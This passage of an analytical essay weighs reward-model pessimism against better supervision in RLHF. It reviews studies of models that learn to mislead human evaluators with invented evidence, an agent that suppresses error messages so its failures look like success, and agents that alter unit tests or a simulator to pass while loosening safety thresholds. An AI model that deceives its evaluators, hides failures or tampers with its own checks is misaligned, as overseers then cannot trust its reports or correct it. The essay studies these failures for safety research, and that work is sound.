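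Expert judgements are much more expensive. If an expert earns $90 an hour and needs ten minutes to check a pair, 200 judgements cost $3,000. Smaller biases take more judgements to detect: a 53% preference, as in the rater-state example, takes about 2,200 independent judgements, or $33,000 of expert time, and more if the experts' errors are correlated. It therefore makes sense to ask the original raters first and spend most of the expert budget on exploits they approve of. Some of it should still go to pairs on which the raters and the reward model agree, because a bias that nobody has noticed yet would appear as agreement.

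## Whether pessimism addresses the errors that matter for safety

Confidence-bound pessimism protects against errors that the comparisons leave uncertain, so it makes AI systems safer only if their most dangerous errors are of this kind. A sceptic can argue that they aren't:

1. Developers can reduce estimation error by paying for more comparisons.
2. The most dangerous errors are those that raters approve of, because nobody stops them.
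3. A confidence bound treats whatever raters consistently approve of as settled.
4. The guarantees of pessimism therefore miss the most dangerous errors.

This argument combines claims that different researchers make separately. The conclusion follows from the premises, but none of the premises is true without qualification.

### Whether money can buy enough comparisons

Xu and colleagues attribute reward hacking to the limited size of preference datasets and therefore recommend pessimism. A sceptic can accept this explanation and conclude that the problem is temporary, because datasets grow.

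More comparisons may reveal little about answers unlike those in the data. Aouad and colleagues derived a limit on how much any method, including a pessimistic one, can gain from a given number of comparisons. Pessimism can prevent losses from trusting unreliable scores, but it can't supply information missing from the data.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that no realistic budget would be enough for a very capable agent. Their agent knows its environment perfectly and maximizes a fixed proxy reward that depends only on outcomes. They compare two levels of true reward:

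- The contemporary value is the best average that a policy can achieve if it contains no information about the environment or the designers' goals. A robot with a randomly initialized network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless.
- The primordial value is the best average that results from expertly maximizing a reward that contains no such information. A superintelligent robot that maximized a random function of its camera images might rearrange the world to produce them.

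They assume that the primordial value is close to zero and much lower than the contemporary value, and call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V between the two. To stay above V, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

(1/a) · [V log₂(V/ε) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − ε))].

Here ε is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward achieved that way. The number a is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome it aimed for. If a is small, the agent cannot reach most safe outcomes in any given environment, so the proxy has to identify a great many of them.

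With the invented values V = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the bracket is about 2.3 bits. If a = 10⁻⁹, the proxy needs 2.3 billion bits. Each comparison label carries at most one bit, so developers would need at least 2.3 billion comparisons, about 150 times the 15 million StackExchange comparisons in *WorldPM*. Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement could be far larger, since just describing one outcome of a coding agent's work might take terabytes.

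The theorem doesn't assume that raters make mistakes, so it supports the view that missing information can remain a problem even with perfect raters. But it does assume that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one disastrous blackout reveals nothing about the next. A second theorem lets similar outcomes share a reward but still treats the groups as independent of each other. A real reward model might learn a rule that covers many groups, such as that blackouts are bad. Marklund and colleagues leave other forms of generalization to future work, so their result shows that the shortage could be insurmountable but doesn't establish that it is for language models.

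### Wrong answers that convince people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* gives a reason to worry most about errors that people approve of. People can recognize and reject bad answers that exploit only the reward model, but if the answers also fool people, the developers may believe that the policy has improved.

The study tested whether ordinary RLHF has this effect, using two tasks and a 7-billion-parameter policy for each. One policy answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote programs. For the questions, the researchers tried a reward model trained on judgements of such arguments and a general one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' answers. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the code passed the two simplest unit tests for the problem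 and 0 otherwise.

They then paid 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs, with limits of 3 and 10 minutes. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements and could run the programs on test cases of their own. For each task, the researchers sampled 250 questions and compared outputs from before and after reinforcement learning:

| | Questions, specialized reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
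|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Share of judgements that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs judged correct | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. On the questions with the specialized reward, evaluators did worse than if they had guessed between the two options. Carelessness doesn't explain this, since they used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained model argued for wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. When the researchers trained on correctness instead, the model's wrong outputs misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards were the cause.

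More labels from these evaluators would have confirmed many of the errors. But the experiment doesn't show that all of the errors came from raters. The people whose judgements trained the specialized reward model had no time limit, so they might have rejected arguments that fooled evaluators who had three minutes. Some errors may also have started as estimation errors in the reward model that happened to fool people too.

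The study dates from 2024 and used models that are small by current standards. Work from 2026 supports the mechanism less directly. Shapira and colleagues showed that raters' preference for agreement can persist even with unlimited comparisons, and Rentschler and Roberts found that a model could learn to satisfy several evaluator models with empty assurances. Neither group tested again whether training makes people worse judges.

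Even if RLHF produces errors that people approve of, those errors may not be the most dangerous. People can reject a bad answer only if they see it before it does harm. If an agent deletes a company's records because the reward model overrated a command missing from its training data, the harm occurs even if every rater would have objected. Gaps in the training data can therefore be as dangerous as rater bias when a policy acts without review.

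### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters can also approve of a bad action because they don't see all of it. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, also from 2024, analyses raters who judge an agent from incomplete observations. In one example, raters see only the log of an agent that has installed graphics drivers and can now stop or try to install another package, CUDA. The installation succeeds half the time. The agent can also run it with a command that hides error messages.

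If the log mentions the drivers but not CUDA, raters don't know whether the agent stopped or hid a failure. Suppose they consider both equally likely. They then value what they see at the average of the two true rewards:

| What happened | What the log contains about CUDA | True reward | Reward as raters see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation succeeded | A success message | 11 | 11 |
| Installation failed openly | An error message | −4 | −4 |
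| Installation failed and the agent hid it | Nothing | −5 | −2 |
| Agent stopped after the drivers | Nothing | 1 | −2 |

Installing with normal logging has an average true reward of (11 − 4)/2 = 3.5, and raters give it the same value. Hiding errors has an average true reward of (11 − 5)/2 = 3, but raters value it at (11 − 2)/2 = 4.5. The learned reward is therefore 1 higher for hiding errors, although the true reward is 0.5 lower. This happens even with unlimited comparisons, as long as raters trust an empty log too much. If they thought an empty log meant a hidden failure more than five times in six, the learned reward would be higher for normal logging.

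The paper calls this deceptive inflation. The policy scores higher because it makes raters overestimate it by more than they would overestimate the best policy. The opposite failure is overjustification, in which a policy gives up true reward to avoid looking worse than it is. For example, an agent might prove that it did the work by printing long logs that nobody wants. The paper assumes that what happened fully determines what raters see. Under that assumption, it proves that any policy that is optimal under the learned reward but not under the true reward must show at least one of these failures when compared with a truly optimal policy that is not optimal under the learned reward.

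### What a confidence bound treats as settled

In this example the sceptic's third premise is correct. As comparisons accumulate, the interval for the advantage of hiding errors narrows around 1, and a pessimist chooses to hide them, just as it eventually chose the flattering answer that 60% of raters preferred. Xu and colleagues' guarantee doesn't help either, because it assumes unbiased raters.

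But the interval depends on the assumed model of the rater. If developers knew what raters believed when they saw an empty log, they could account for those beliefs when inferring rewards from the raters' choices. *When Your AIs Deceive You* tested this correction in four small simulations and found that it led to the best policy in three where standard RLHF had not.

The example above was the exception. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the raters' choices determine only the average value of the two kinds of success. If raters consider both kinds equally likely, a value of 11 for each fits their choices as well as 1 for normal success and 21 for success with errors suppressed. Under the second pair, hiding errors is the better policy. Correcting the model of the rater has therefore turned part of the rater bias into uncertainty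 about the reward that the raters' choices can't resolve.

Pessimism can handle an unidentified reward. Suppose developers know the other values in the table and that either kind of success is worth at least 7. The worst case is then (7 − 4)/2 = 1.5 for normal logging and (7 − 5)/2 = 1 for hiding errors. Stopping is worth 1, so the pessimist correctly chooses normal logging. If success might be worth as little as 1, the pessimist stops after the drivers and forgoes 2.5. The pessimist never prefers hiding errors to normal logging, because a hidden failure is worse than an open one.

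The paper suggests acting conservatively under this kind of uncertainty but doesn't test it. The main obstacle is that developers rarely know what raters believe about things the raters can't see. When the raters' choices and assumed beliefs completely determine the reward, small mistakes about those beliefs cause only small errors in the learned reward. If developers wrongly assume that raters see everything, pessimism won't reveal the mistake.

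### Staying close to a trusted policy

A penalty on distance from the reference policy doesn't depend on a correct model of the rater, and the chi-squared bound limits the damage from reward errors of any origin. If the reference policy hides errors 1% of the time, the learned advantage of 1 raises this to 7% under a KL penalty with β = 0.5. Without a penalty, the optimized policy always hides them.

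When raters are biased, the KL penalty still protects against overoptimization but pessimism does not. This counts against Xu and colleagues' claim that a pessimistic reward model makes the penalty unnecessary. They also argue that the penalty excludes good policies that happen to be far from the data, so dropping it would be an advantage if estimation error were the only problem.

Marklund and colleagues also recommend limiting optimization. They prove that some proxies with arbitrarily little information improve on the contemporary value when the agent optimizes them weakly enough. Their agent incurs a KL penalty for departing from a mixture of the best uninformed policies, and the theorem requires that some of these policies are sometimes truly better than others.

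The theorem guarantees that such a proxy exists, but not that a developer's own proxy is one. In the earlier flattery example, with c = 1 and d = 1.5, even the slightest optimization made answers worse.

The starting policy also differs from the ones developers use. It is uninformed and so cannot do much damage, whereas a pretrained language model can already flatter and mislead. Keeping the trained policy close to the pretrained model prevents large changes, but it also preserves any harmful behavior that model already has.

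### Avoiding unprecedented events

Another argument for pessimism is that exploits are often unusual answers, but the evidence for this is mixed. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, most of the gain came from avoiding unfamiliar answers. But OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update because of flattery, which was a familiar kind of answer.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, build an agent that avoids novelty on principle. It is pessimistic about how the world works instead of only about the reward. Its world-models predict observations and rewards from everything that has happened so far. At each step, the agent does the following:

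1. It updates the probability of each world-model using Bayes' rule.
2. It keeps the most probable models until together they hold more than a share β of the total probability.
3. It finds the policy with the best worst-case reward among those models.
4. It estimates how well a mentor would do, and lets the mentor act if this estimate exceeds the worst-case reward by more than a random margin. The mentor is a person or a policy that designers already consider safe.

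The agent also defers to the mentor if the worst-case reward is zero. The theory assumes that the set of world-models contains the true one, that the set of mentor-models contains the mentor's policy, and that the agent's actual rewards never fall below some positive minimum. It doesn't assume that the environment is simple or that the agent can recover from mistakes.

Under these assumptions, the agent's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. A separate theorem shows that, for any event within a chosen class of complexity, designers can set β high enough to make the probability that the agent is ever the first to cause it as small as they like. They don't need to know how to define the event.

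No experience can rule out a world-model in which an unprecedented event ruins everything. If β is high enough, the agent keeps such a model under consideration. An agent that has never seen a blackout will therefore avoid causing one, even if raters would mistakenly have approved of the action that led to it. This protects against some rater errors that an ordinary confidence bound does not.

The theorem doesn't cover harms that have happened before. Flattery, for example, has many precedents, and if the agent's rewards come from raters who enjoy it, an accurate world-model predicts a high reward for it. The theorem also doesn't distinguish between good and bad events. An agent that avoids every unprecedented event can't be the first to cure a disease unless its mentor takes the decisive step, yet such discoveries are among the main reasons for building these agents.

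Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the exact method is computationally intractable, but they hope that approximations will preserve its safety in practice. The penalties on distance and disagreement that developers can compute don't have the exact method's safety guarantee.

### Rewards computed by a program

On some tasks, developers can compute the reward with a program, such as one that checks whether code passes its unit tests, instead of learning it from preference data. The reward then has no estimation error and no confidence interval. Shapira and colleagues suggest treating a systematic bias in such a reward as a specification failure, because a correct verifier would distinguish good results from bad ones.

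The programming experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* used a reward of this kind. The researchers chose two simple tests to imitate evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The full dataset had about 34 tests per problem. After training, wrong programs could pass all the tests an evaluator wrote, although training had never used those tests. The programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their tests.

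A pessimist could treat two tests as a small sample of all the inputs a program should handle, and discount a program that has passed only two. This would encourage developers to write more tests, but a fixed formula for the discount would underestimate the problem. Optimization selects programs that pass the chosen tests, so the test results stop being a fair sample of how the programs behave on other inputs.

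More tests don't help if the agent can alter them. Marklund and colleagues describe a hypothetical coding agent that manages a power grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and the results of periodic simulation tests. Most outages happen because safety systems shut equipment down, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds. It then modifies the simulator so that its code still passes. The reward improves, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises.

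They compare this to a 2026 report by Zhong and colleagues of agents modifying unit tests to raise their benchmark scores. The comparison shows that such tampering happens in practice, but not how often training on programmatic rewards produces it. Marklund and colleagues add that developers can usually patch a loophole once they know about it. The real difficulty, in their view, is that nobody can list all the loopholes in advance.

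A pessimist could treat the program as evidence about the true reward rather than as its definition. For the power grid, one candidate reward might count outages, and another might count both outages and dangerous sensor readings. If the two agree while the thresholds stay fixed but disagree once the agent loosens them, worst-case reasoning favours leaving the thresholds alone. But designers who start from a program have to choose the alternatives themselves, so someone has to think of including the second reward. Data from human comparisons would at least determine how wide the confidence set should be, given a model of the raters.

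### Pessimism and better supervision

Better supervision tries to make the reward more accurate, whereas pessimism limits how much a policy can exploit its errors:

| Source of error | What pessimism offers | What better supervision offers |
|---|---|---|
| Too few comparisons of familiar answers | A guarantee that improves as data accumulate | Less noisy judgements |
| Answers that raters have never seen | Avoidance of such answers, including good ones | Judgements of the ones that developers find |
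| Raters who miss something important | A limit on the damage, if the policy stays near a safe reference | The missing information |
| Raters who approve of a known harm | The same limit | Different raters or an explicit correction |
| A loophole in a programmatic reward | The same limit | Better tests that the agent can't alter |

Xu and colleagues claim that pessimism works against errors from limited data, while Cohen and Hutter claim that it protects against unprecedented events. These claims conflict less than the sceptical argument might suggest, because they concern different problems. Neither group claims that pessimism corrects a reward that raters have consistently got wrong.

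*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* calls for more research on helping evaluators, for example by breaking tasks into parts, generating test cases, or having models criticize or debate each other's answers. It warns that most studies of such methods had not tested them on misleading errors. Such tests matter because, in the paper's own results, a detector that had identified flawed programs from a deliberately corrupted model almost perfectly was not much better than chance on programs produced by ordinary RLHF.

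*When Your AIs Deceive You* suggests combining many cheap judgements based on partial information with a few expensive ones based on full information. It also suggests letting raters ask the policy about what they can't see, though this requires a way to get truthful answers. Marklund and colleagues consider learning people's preferences continually during deployment, partly because limiting an agent's capabilities also makes it less useful.

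Better supervision can also make pessimism less restrictive. If better judgements halve the reward's error, the chi-squared bound lets developers aim for a policy with four times the coverage factor at the same maximum regret. They would still need an independent check to know that the error had halved.
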